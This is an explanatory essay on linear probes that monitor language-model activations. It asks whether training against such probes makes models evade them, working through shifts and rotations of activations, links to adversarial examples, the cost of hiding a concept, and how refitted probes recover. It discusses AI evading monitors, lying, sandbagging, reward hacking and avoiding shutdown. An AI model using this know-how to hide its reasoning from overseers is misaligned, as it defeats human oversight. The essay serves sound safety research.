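# Why simple linear detectors are easy targets for optimization, and what evading them costs

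## What a linear detector is and what it means to train against one

A linear detector, usually called a linear probe, is a small classifier that computes a score for some concept, such as harmfulness or dishonesty, from the numbers inside a language model as it runs. Developers ordinarily use a probe to monitor a model, and step in when the score gets too high. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put similar probes, not all of them linear, into public versions of Gemini to catch misuse.

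A more disputed use is training, in which the developer changes the model to lower the score, hoping that the unwanted behaviour will go with it. Some argue that a linear probe is so simple a target that training will rearrange the model's internal numbers without changing the behaviour. Others argue that this rearrangement reduces the model's performance (an "obfuscation tax"), which can make changing the behaviour easier than evading the probe.

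### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector through a series of layers, of which GPT-3 has 96. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token.

The standard account of how these vectors build up comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its own result back in. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step from one layer to the next as

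h(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(l) + MLP(l)

where the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens and the MLP part does further processing at the token itself. Nothing overwrites the vector wholesale. What a layer has written stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a detector halfway up the stack has access to most of what the model has worked out by then. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

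A single number in this vector need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. Directions are a better place to look for meaning. A very simple way to find one for harmfulness is to average the activations over many harmful requests and subtract the average over many harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction this way in three open chat models. When they added it to the activations for a harmless question about how to "kill the lights" in a room, the model tended to treat the question as harmful. So, at least in those models, the direction affects the model's behavior as well as correlating with harmfulness.

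The general idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong form, which covers every concept a network uses, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form covers only some concepts, and the survey's positive findings include truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). How well a linear probe works depends a lot on how one defines the concept. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, linear probes told black pieces from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when researchers used "mine" and "yours" instead.

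Researchers have not settled why directions arise. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, reports an argument that predicting the next token by gradient descent pushes a model towards them. But the formal results, as Lee and colleagues observe, apply to the last layer, while experiments tend to find the cleanest linear structure in the middle layers. For detection, why directions arise matters less than the fact that they do. A concept is linearly decodable if some linear probe can read it from the activations, but this does not show that the model uses it.

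### The linear probe

The probe itself is one line of arithmetic:

z(h) = w·h + b

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights, one for each dimension. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant that shifts the total. One common way to get w is to use the difference of averages just described. The other, logistic regression, adjusts w and b on labelled examples until the scores separate the two classes as well as they can.

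Suppose an activation had three numbers instead of several thousand. Over many harmful requests the average activation is (3, 0, 4), and over many harmless ones it is (1, 1, 4). Subtracting gives w = (2, −1, 0). Midway between the two averages w·h comes to 3.5, so setting b = −3.5 puts the zero point there. The harmful average now scores 2.5 and the harmless average −2.5. A new request comes in with activation (2.5, 0.5, 9):

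z = 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 9 − 3.5 = 1.0

With a threshold of zero, the probe flags it. The 9 in the third position is far from anything in the examples, but it has no effect because its weight is zero.

Raising the threshold above zero gives fewer false alarms but more misses. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a lie detector of this kind. It caught about 35% of lies when they allowed no false alarms, and 99.8% when they let it flag a quarter of truthful answers.

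Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare probes without first choosing a threshold. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes it as the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.0. Suppose three harmful requests score 2.5, 1.0 and −0.5, and three harmless ones score 0.2, −1.0 and −2.5. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If we subtract 3 from all six scores, a probe with a threshold of zero flags nothing, but the AUROC is still 0.89 because the order is the same. A probe can therefore stop flagging harmful requests at its old threshold even though all the information it used to detect them is still present.

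A probe can also look much better than it is. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on new examples of the kind used to fit them. On role-play scenarios, where the model plays a character with a reason to lie, the best of their five probes scored 0.706. They suspect the model's small size is partly responsible, because an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on the same scenarios. Either way, a probe's score is only a proxy for deception, even before anyone trains against it.

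### Why train on a probe score, and how

Most training after the initial stage works on outputs. People or other models rate the answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. But an answer can earn a high rating for bad reasons. The rater may miss a lie, or the model may behave well only in situations that look like training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) starts from this problem and suggests that superficial compliance could be harder if the objective applies to the model's internals. Nanda (2026) similarly argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that some things may be easier to specify from the internals than from the answer, such as "Did it do something for the right reasons?"

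There is decent evidence that activations can show what the output does not. Zhao and colleagues found that when their models accepted harmful requests, the activations at the end of the request still mostly resembled those of harmful requests. In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), two models gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, but only one was lying. A probe more complex than a linear one could tell them apart almost without error. Probes are also attractive because they add very little computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its probe-based reward costs about a ninetieth as much as the large model with web search that supplied the ground truth.

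The score can enter training as a term in the loss, the number that training tries to make small. At each step the training program computes a gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each of the model's weights, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a small model on toxic comments with the loss

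L = L(language modelling) + λ × p(h)

where p(h) is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic and λ sets how much that counts. The gradient passes through the probe into the model. Since the gradient of z with respect to h is simply w, every step carries exact information about which way to push the activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses a slightly different term, max(0, 1 + z). The request that scored 1.0 above would cost 2 under this rule, and the cost would vanish once its score had fallen to −1.

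In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, each answer gets a number called the reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. When the probe score is used as the reward, no gradient passes through the probe. This may or may not protect the probe, depending on how the reward affects the model's weights. Prasad and colleagues used probe scores in this way to teach a model to retract or correct its own false claims. Their probe read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training, so the model in training could not increase its reward by rearranging its own internals and had to change its text.

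A developer can also use the score only to decide which of several answers counts as better. In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz had their model write five answers to each prompt, then trained it to prefer the answer with the lowest toxicity score to the one with the highest. Cundy and Gleave use their detector still more indirectly, to decide who reviews each answer. Suspicious answers go to a careful reviewer, and the rest go to a cheaper reviewer who prefers a convincing lie to the truth. A truthful answer is worth 1, a lie that the detector catches is worth −1, and a lie that gets past it is worth 2, so a model that can lie undetected still has an incentive to do so.

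The developer can take any of these routes with a fixed probe, whose weights stay the same throughout training (papers often call it "frozen"), or with an updated probe, which the developer keeps refitting to the model's current activations.

Training on a score alone could ruin the model, since gibberish may score very well. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In reinforcement learning, Cundy and Gleave write the quantity to maximise as

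J = R − β × D

where R is the reward, D measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the price of moving. D is the average, over what the trained model produces, of the logarithm of its probability divided by the original one. If the original model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and training moves this to 90% and 10%, then D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If nothing changes it is zero. Versions differ in detail. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* takes the divergence in the opposite direction and applies it only to ordinary, benign exchanges, which leaves the answers to harmful requests free to change. All of them compare outputs. The activations can move any distance at no charge, provided that the output probabilities come out the same.

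### Changed behaviour and evasion

Goodhart's law, in the wording that Cundy and Gleave quote, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This can happen to a probe. Suppose training changes the activation for the earlier example request from (2.5, 0.5, 9) to (1.5, 0.5, 9), which lowers the score from 1.0 to −1.0. The activation may have moved because the model now refuses the request, which is the changed behaviour the developer wanted. Or the model may give the same harmful answer as before, with only the first number in the activation changed. This is evasion, where the detector score falls but the behaviour continues. The score is −1.0 in both cases, so the developer can't tell which one happened from the score or from how fast it fell.

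In the harmfulness experiments of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training against fixed probes drove the probe term in the loss to zero. Judged by that term alone, the runs would have looked successful, but a separate grade for the harmfulness of the model's answers stayed above 0.40 in every one of them.

An experiment therefore needs a measure of behaviour that does not depend on the probe. Cundy and Gleave used another language model, GPT-4o, to classify each answer as deceptive or not, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time. Many experiments also fit a new probe to the model's activations after training, because the concept may still be linearly decodable even if the model evades the old probe. This test does not measure whether the behaviour has stopped.

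## The case that a linear detector is easy to evade

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the best-known statement of this position in June 2022. His *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, includes the line "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He reasoned that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both fewer bad thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He had in mind any detector, and systems much more capable than today's. He did not say how much of the pressure goes towards each outcome. The rest of the case is largely an attempt to show that, with a linear probe, most of it goes towards making bad thoughts harder to detect.

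In March 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, published "The Most Forbidden Technique" on his site, thezvi. He argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, not on the method that produced it or the technique they use to inspect that method. In his view, training on the inspection technique teaches the model "to obfuscate its thinking", which hides that thinking from developers when they most need to see it. The training may fail to remove the unwanted behaviour, and it may also leave the developer with a monitor that no longer works.

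*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) supports some training of this kind but calls Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's argument "100% right" for language models. Byrnes attributes the problem to the detector's output producing a gradient that changes the same part of the model the detector reads. He thinks the human brain avoids the most direct form of this problem. A person's beliefs about a friend's suffering can trigger an innate reward, but on his account the reward adjusts desires, which the brain stores and updates separately from beliefs. A language model has no such separation. Byrnes would make an exception for detectors so good that training could not produce bad thoughts they miss, which he considers unlikely.

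Another version needs no gradient through the detector. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares training to natural selection. The detector eliminates the bad behaviours it catches, further training produces new ones, and the detector again eliminates only some of them. If a detector catches 95 out of 100 bad behaviours, the five that remain are all ones it misses.

The version of the argument most specific to linear probes comes from AI safety forums. A behavior like reward hacking, where a model games the test instead of doing the task, probably depends on computations in many parts of the network, while a linear probe reads only one direction. Gradient descent could lower the probe's score by removing those computations or by slightly rotating that one direction, and the rotation looks like a far smaller change. This is an intuition about relative difficulty,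 but some of it can be worked out exactly.

### Shifting the activations

A probe with a threshold of zero has a boundary made up of all the activations that score exactly zero. An activation with score z lies at a distance of

|z| / ‖w‖

from that boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The reason is short. Subtracting t times w from the activation lowers the score by t‖w‖², so t = z/‖w‖² brings the score to zero, and the vector subtracted has length |z|/‖w‖. No shorter move will do, because movement at right angles to w has no effect on the score. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this distance to say when small changes can fool a linear classifier: when the score is small compared with ‖w‖.

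In the earlier three-number example, the request had activation (2.5, 0.5, 9) and scored 1.0 under the weights (2, −1, 0). Since ‖w‖ is √5, or about 2.24, the boundary is only 1.0/2.24 ≈ 0.45 away. Moving the activation to (2.1, 0.7, 9) reaches it.

The next example uses invented numbers for a model of more realistic size. The residual stream has d = 4,096 dimensions and w has length 1. Harmful requests score +2 on average and benign requests −2. Within each class the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose training adds the same vector, −3w, to every activation.

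| | Harmful mean | Benign mean | Gap | Harmful requests above zero | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | +2 | −2 | 4 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| Every activation shifted by −3 | −1 | −5 | 4 | 15.9% | 0.998 |
| Only harmful activations shifted by −3 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.76 |

The common shift moves the mean score for harmful requests well below the threshold, so the probe now misses five in six of them. But the gap between the classes is still 4, so a developer could restore the original detector by lowering the threshold to −3.

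The move is also small relative to the activation. If each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation has a typical size of 1, the whole vector has a length of about 64, the square root of 4,096. A move of 3 is less than 5% of that length, and it changes each number by about 0.05 if it is spread evenly over the dimensions.

Training against a linear probe pushes towards a common shift because the gradient is w for every request. The pushes from different harmful requests therefore all point the same way and never cancel. In a model whose layers have bias terms (fixed vectors that a layer adds to its output), changing one bias is enough to produce the shift. A layer after the probe can then add 3w back, so only the layers in between receive a slightly altered vector. The experiments discussed later address whether trained models really shift in this way.

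The last row of the table is different because moving only the harmful activations destroys much of the information the probe was using, and no new threshold can recover it. The model must also do more to produce this shift. A layer that shifts only harmful requests must first distinguish them from benign ones, so the distinction must still exist somewhere earlier in the network.

### Rotating the representation

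A model can also keep all the information and move it to a different direction. Call the residual stream x, and let R stand for any matrix with which a layer reads from it. Choose an invertible matrix A. Multiply everything that writes to the residual stream by A, so that the stream becomes Ax, and multiply everything that reads from it by A's inverse. Each layer then computes

(R A⁻¹)(A x) = R x

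which is what it computed before. The outputs are identical. The old probe, however, now computes

w·(A x) + b = (Aᵀw)·x + b

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A (A with its rows and columns swapped). In effect the probe reads the direction Aᵀw of the original model instead of the direction w, and that could be a direction that has nothing to do with harmfulness.

In the three-number example, the average harmful activation was (3, 0, 4) and the average benign one was (1, 1, 4). Suppose A is the rotation that moves each number one place to the left and the first number to the end. The averages become (0, 4, 3) and (1, 4, 1). The old probe, with weights (2, −1, 0) and constant −3.5, scores them −7.5 and −5.5, so it flags neither and now ranks the harmful average below the benign one. A new probe fitted by the same difference of averages has weights (−1, 0, 2), which are the old weights rotated in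 the same way. It scores the averages 2.5 and −2.5, the same as the old probe did before the rotation.

Real transformers put a limit on A, because a layer does not read the residual stream directly. It normalises the vector first. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length. (It usually rescales each entry as well, but engineers can fold that step into the next matrix.) An arbitrary A does not survive this. Suppose A doubles the first number. The vector (3, 0, 4), of length 5, becomes (6, 0, 4), of length 7.2, while (0, 3, 4), also of length 5, stays the same. RMSNorm then divides the two by different amounts, and no fixed matrix further on can correct for that. As *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) explains, any invertible matrix works in a model without normalisation, but with it the argument needs orthogonal matrices. These rotate or reflect the space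 without changing any lengths, and their inverse is simply their transpose. (A uniform change of scale would also pass, since RMSNorm cancels it.)

Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved the resulting theorem and called it computational invariance. They apply an orthogonal matrix Q to the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and to the output of every layer. They apply Q's transpose wherever a layer reads those vectors, and to the final matrix that produces the model's predictions. The network then gives the same results. Some transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all entries are equal, so arbitrary rotations no longer preserve the network's results. Ashkboos and colleagues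 fold the subtraction into neighbouring matrices, after which any rotation works again.

General invertible matrices can also be used, but they take more work. *DOTResize* (2025), a method for making models smaller, splits each one into an orthogonal part, which passes through RMSNorm, and a remainder, which it absorbs elsewhere in the calculation. There is little need for this in evasion, since rotations alone offer plenty of options.

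Engineers apply such rotations to real models. *QuaRot* (2024) uses them to make models run at low numerical precision. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate a model so that its least-used directions line up with particular coordinates, then delete those coordinates. With 25% of the coordinates deleted, Llama-2 70B kept 96% of its performance on a set of standard tasks, but its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 3.32 to 4.60. So the residual stream has a good deal of little-used space, though the model does make some use of it.

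Rotation is an attractive way to evade a probe because nothing in ordinary training opposes it. An exact rotation leaves the outputs unchanged, so it affects neither the KL penalty nor the language-modelling loss. A space of d dimensions has d(d−1)/2 independent rotations, or about 8.4 million when d is 4,096. Only 4,095 of these tilt the direction the probe reads, one for each dimension at right angles to w. Optimization can use them to reduce the probe term without raising the other two.

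A small rotation may be enough to evade the probe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that almost every activation has the value −10 along another direction u, at right angles to w. Rotating the activations by 17 degrees in the plane of w and u adds part of that constant to the probe's score. The harmful mean drops from +2 to about −1, and the benign mean from −2 to about −4.8. The gap between the means along w only shrinks from 4 to about 3.8, so in practice this rotation looks almost the same as a shift.

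### Adding more probes

Training against K linear probes at once still leaves at least d − K dimensions in which a d-dimensional activation can move without changing any score. Each probe constrains one weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so K probes constrain at most K sums, and fewer if some of the weight vectors are linear combinations of others. With 100 probes and 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,996 dimensions remain.

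The same counting argument applies to rotation. Let δ be the difference between the average harmful activation and the average benign one. A rotation can point δ in any direction, including one at right angles to all 100 weight vectors, and every probe then gives the two averages the same score. Spreading the probes over the network makes little difference. With one probe at each of 96 layers, there are at most 96 different versions of δ, and a single rotation can move them all into the 4,000 or more dimensions that no probe reads.

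Adding probes increases the size of the single shift needed to lower all their scores. If the weight vectors are at right angles to one another and each has length 1, lowering all K scores by 3 takes a shift of length 3√K. For 100 probes that is 30, nearly half the length of the activation in the invented example, and it would be hard to keep a shift that large from affecting later layers. But probes for the same concept will usually point in similar directions. If every pair of weight vectors has a cosine of 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees), the shift needed for all 100 is only about 4.2. A developer therefore gets the most protection from probes that point in very different directions, but it's hard to find many such probes for the same concept.

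### The parallel with adversarial examples

Computer-vision researchers encountered the same geometry a decade earlier in adversarial examples, which are inputs, often images, that someone has altered very slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that linear behaviour in a space of many dimensions is enough to produce them. Early explanations had attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

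Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. Against a linear classifier the most effective change adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative (or the reverse, to lower the score). With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score moves by

ε × m × n

The limit on each pixel does not depend on n, but the total effect grows with n. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as many linear probes, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% when they changed pixels by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compare the effect to "accidental steganography", because a linear model responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, even when other signals, like the 9 in the earlier three-number example, are much larger.

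Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier, a change in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest change that crosses the boundary, or 64 times as long when d is 4,096. In the invented example, a harmful request at the mean is 2 away from the boundary along w, but a random change would have to be about 128 long to cross it, twice the length of the activation itself. This helps explain how the same probe can be a reliable monitor and a poor training target. Changes unrelated to the probe will rarely push an activation across the boundary, but a gradient through the probe points along the shortest path across it.

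The attacker doesn't need to aim precisely. If it can move only within a random subspace of m dimensions, the move it needs is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one. With 1% of the dimensions that factor is 10, so a request at the mean could cross the boundary with a move of about 20. Even if training could alter the activations in only a few dozen random directions, it could cross with a much shorter move than a random one would need.

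Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) showed in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that the distance between the averages of the two classes limits how robust any accurate linear classifier can be, however its weights are chosen. They illustrate this with small images that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, where the vertical-line images are very slightly brighter. A linear classifier can sort these images without error by adding up the brightness, but it ignores the line's direction, and a barely visible change in brightness reverses its answer.

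Something similar may happen in language models. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as the system prompt or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points depending on the setting. If a probe relies on such cues, training could also lower its score by teaching the model to drop the cues and keep the behaviour.

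The linear explanation of adversarial examples is disputed for deep networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* described it in 2016 as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that deep image classifiers are unusually nonlinear in the directions that fool them, which contradicts the assumption behind the explanation. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) lists several rival accounts, including one in which classifiers rely on features that are predictive but easy to disturb. The original calculation still applies exactly to a linear probe, because the probe is linear by construction.

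Linearity also rules out the standard defence of training a model to give a constant answer near each training example. A deep network can in principle learn to do this while still giving different answers for different examples. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear model cannot, because its score changes at the same rate everywhere. Making a linear probe less sensitive to small changes therefore also makes it less sensitive to the concept.

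The analogy is imperfect because the attacker in these vision experiments edits the input directly, one image at a time, while training against a probe can change activations only by changing the model's weights. Those weights affect the activations for every input, as well as the model's answers.

### From a possible escape to an actual one

The geometry shows that activations can change to evade a linear probe with little harm to the model's performance, but not that gradient descent will find such a change. An engineer can rotate a model by computing Q and multiplying every matrix by it at once. Training has to get there in small steps, and the gradient of the probe term reaches only the weights before the probe. The later layers adjust their reading matrices only once the model's answers get worse and the KL penalty or the language-modelling loss corrects them. The model may therefore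 perform worse on the way to an exact rotation, even though the completed rotation does no harm.

Rotating the residual stream at only one layer is difficult in a standard transformer, because its layers can only add to the stream. To turn one direction locally, they must cancel the old component and write a new one. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a different rotation for each block, because the activations at different blocks did not line up. They had to insert an extra matrix, which a standard transformer lacks, into the connection that carries the residual stream forward.

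Training also does not treat all rotated versions of a model alike. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report that individual coordinates of the residual stream have special significance in trained models, contrary to theory. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales its steps separately for each parameter, and rule out layer normalisation as the cause. Two models that differ by a rotation compute the same function, but Adam would update them differently. The number of possible rotations is therefore a poor guide to how likely training is to produce any of them.

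The forum argument also has a gap. It compares slightly rotating one direction with rebuilding a large circuit, but behaviour can change without any rebuilding. A chat model can already refuse requests, and Zhao and colleagues changed how their models treated a question by adding a single direction to the activations. If a small change can trigger a refusal, evading the detector loses much of its advantage over changing the behaviour. The argument is stronger for behaviours to which the model has no existing alternative.

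Even if training finds a shift or a rotation, only the old probe fails. Refitting the constant b undoes a common shift. After a rotation by Q, a probe with weights Qw gives every activation the same score as before training, so its AUROC is unchanged. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) relies on this kind of recovery in its answer to Mowshowitz. It argues that no signal should be off limits in advance, provided the developer holds out other measures that do not fail along with it. Probes suit this purpose because a developer can fit some on different data or at different layers and retrain them after training.

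Holding some probes out of training is not enough unless they are also retrained, because a single rotation can disable fixed probes at every layer, including the held-out ones. A uniform shift is less effective against held-out probes. If a held-out probe's weights are at 60 degrees to those of the training probe, a shift that lowers the training probe's scores by 3 lowers the held-out probe's scores by only 1.5, so a harmful request that scored +2 on the held-out probe still scores +0.5.

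Retraining the probe requires labelled examples. These are easy to get for harmful requests, because a person can read the request and label it. They may be harder to get for deception, because the developer needs cases in which the trained model is known to be lying, and a low score on the old probe gives the developer no reason to look for them.

A developer who has labels can also refit the probe throughout training. Each refit corrects for any earlier shift or rotation, so neither can keep the score down for long. To keep it down, training would have to shrink the gap of 4 itself, either by making harmful and benign requests hard to separate with any linear probe or by changing what the model does.

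## The case that hiding a concept has a cost

If making a concept hard to read also makes the model worse at its job, that counts against evasion during training.

An argument from AI safety forums in 2026 turns this into a rule that training on a probe is worse the more a model can disguise the relevant features without sabotaging its own thinking, and the more strongly training pushes it to have those features. In the main example, a system has learned to avoid shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal, and the prediction is that training against a linear probe would fail. By the same argument, detectors that capture the deep structure of a model's reasoning offer more hope, but these are largely hypothetical.

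*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the interpretability company Goodfire's plan for steering training, gives a good example of how training can push a model to learn a feature. Suppose a model trains on maths solutions written in the voice of a pirate, and the developer wants it to learn only the maths. Deleting the pirate direction from each gradient update fails, because pirate talk still lowers the training loss and the model finds another way to express it. Training probably puts similar pressure on a model to represent deception. The model needs the concept to summarise a crime novel or explain a fraud, even if it never lies to anyone. Training against a probe is therefore unlikely to remove the concept, so it matters what the model loses by disguising it.

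### Undoing the disguise

A concept has no effect on the answer unless some later part of the model reads it. Reading a direction is cheap. A typical neuron in an MLP computes

ReLU(r·h + c)

where r is the neuron's list of weights, c is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The expression in brackets is the same arithmetic as a linear probe, so a neuron in the next layer can pick up a linearly decodable concept in one step. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call linear representations the "natural format" for neural networks, which consist mostly of linear functions. A network can also store information non-linearly and recover it over several layers. Their intuition, which they do not present as a result, is that this is generally inefficient.

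A toy case gives an idea of the price. Suppose that along some direction benign requests have the value 0, while half of the harmful requests have the value +2 and the other half −2. A linear probe on this direction has an AUROC of 0.5, because a harmful request scores above a benign one exactly half the time. A later layer can still separate the two classes by adding up two neurons:

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1)

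This sum equals 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every benign one. Hiding the concept this way requires one extra neuron and often adds a layer of delay, because any computation that combines harmfulness with something else may need the sum first.

One neuron is a negligible part of a layer with 10,000 or more. The bigger difficulty is that the sum is itself linearly decodable. If the layer writes the sum into the residual stream, it stays there, and a probe at the next layer can read it. To avoid this, the layer must write out only the result of using the concept, or a later layer must use neurons to erase the sum. If there are updated probes at many layers, the model has to do this every time it uses the concept. *Toy model of activation obfuscation* reports that probes on several layers made it harder for a small artificial network to hide a feature while still doing the task.

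Hiding can also save space, which complicates the argument. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two properties that researchers often treat as one. A model may store features by adding up directions, and yet a linear probe may be unable to read them back, because features that share dimensions interfere with each other. They asked how many dimensions d a layer needs to store m features if at most k of them are active at once. With non-linear decoding, d on the order of

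k log(m/k)

is enough. If linear probes must be able to read every feature, d has to be at least on the order of

(k²/log k) log(m/k)

Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the width needed with non-linear decoding, but nearly quadruples it with linear decoding. A model that gave up linear decoding could pack more concepts into the same width. However, the non-linear decoder in this theorem solves an optimization problem for every input, which takes far more computation than a neuron does in one step. The theorem doesn't establish whether width or computation is scarcer in a real model. Trained models keep many concepts linearly decodable despite the extra width required, which is some evidence that linear decoding helps them, though it could also be a side effect of gradient descent.

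### Moving a concept that many computations share

In the previous section's invented example, a 17-degree rotation lowered the mean score of harmful requests from +2 to about −1. A neuron that reads the same direction as the probe, with the same threshold, would make the same errors. If the model's refusals depended on that neuron, they would become unreliable. If its tone, content warnings and interpretation of fictional villains also depended on the direction, all of these would get worse until training had adjusted each one. Moving a concept therefore requires changing more of the model when more computations use it.

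A commenter on Byrnes's post uses this to argue that the human brain's response to other people's feelings might be hard to fool, because an accurate model of those feelings is useful for many other things in life. Byrnes replies that this usefulness does not prevent the failure Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz describe, in which the accurate model would still exist but the interpretability tool could not detect it.

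Byrnes is right that usefulness only guarantees that the concept survives somewhere. If many computations share the concept, moving it away from a fixed probe disrupts more of them, but the model can work as well as before once they all read the new direction. Sharing makes a lasting difference if the probe is updated, because the probe then follows the concept to any new direction. To evade it, the model must keep the concept in a form that no linear probe can read, and every computation that uses the concept must decode it. Hiding the concept may take one neuron if a single computation uses it, but hundreds if the whole network relies on it. Computations that had to combine the concept with others in a single step may also no longer fit into the available layers.

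### Damaging the behaviour along with the representation

The behaviour may also depend on the representation the probe reads. If a model needs to represent a statement as false to lie well, weakening that representation should make it a worse liar.

The harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues found is causal evidence of such dependence for judgements of harmfulness. But they also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had minimal impact on the internal judgement of harmfulness, so behaviour can change a great deal with little change in the representation. A model also doesn't obviously need to represent instructions as dangerous in order to write them. I therefore don't expect this mechanism to give much protection against harmful compliance. It looks more promising for sustained lies, where the model must keep track of both the truth and the cover story.

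Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how large the damage must be in the extreme case where no trace of the concept remains. Their subject was fairness, where a prediction should not depend on membership of a group. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of the two groups for which the correct answer is "yes". If the prediction is independent of the group, then

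error₁ + error₀ ≥ |p₁ − p₀|

An independent predictor outputs "yes" at the same rate q in both groups. Its error rate in each group is at least the distance between q and that group's true share of "yes" labels, p₀ or p₁. The two error rates therefore add up to at least |p₁ − p₀|.

Now suppose the two groups are harmful and benign requests, and that refusal is the right response to 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the benign ones. If the activations at some layer carried no information about harmfulness at any token, the finished model's error rates on the two groups would add up to at least 85 percentage points. For example, it might be wrong on 40% of harmful requests and 45% of benign ones. Likewise, a model cannot limit its sabotage to unsupervised moments if nothing in its activations distinguishes them from supervised ones.

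The theorem assumes that no possible detector can find the concept. Zhao and Gordon note that a detector of limited capacity can enforce independence only approximately, which weakens the bound but doesn't remove the tradeoff. A linear probe may enforce almost no independence. In the toy case with values of +2 and −2, the probe can only guess, but the activations still contain enough information to identify every harmful request, so the model need not make any errors.

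### Defining the tax

The term "obfuscation tax" comes from Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, who found that evading monitors reduced a model's performance on a complex task. A general definition is

tax = best task performance without the detector constraint − best task performance with it

where the constraint is that the detector's score stays below its threshold. If the best possible model passes 80% of a set of tests without the constraint and 74% with it, the tax is 6 points. It can never be negative, because any model that satisfies the constraint is also available without it. For the same reason, adding a detector can raise the tax but cannot lower it.

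The task has to require the concept. Otherwise, the best model that evades the detector might lack the concept, and the difference in performance would not measure the effect of hiding it. In practice, nobody can find the best possible model with or without the detector, so experiments compare the models that training produces. If the run with the detector gets stuck at a poor solution, the measured difference will overstate how much hiding the concept hurts performance.

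Hiding a concept could reduce "task performance" in two ways. The model could get worse at ordinary work, such as arithmetic or following instructions, or the hidden behaviour could become less effective, so that a lie is less convincing or harmful instructions are less usable.

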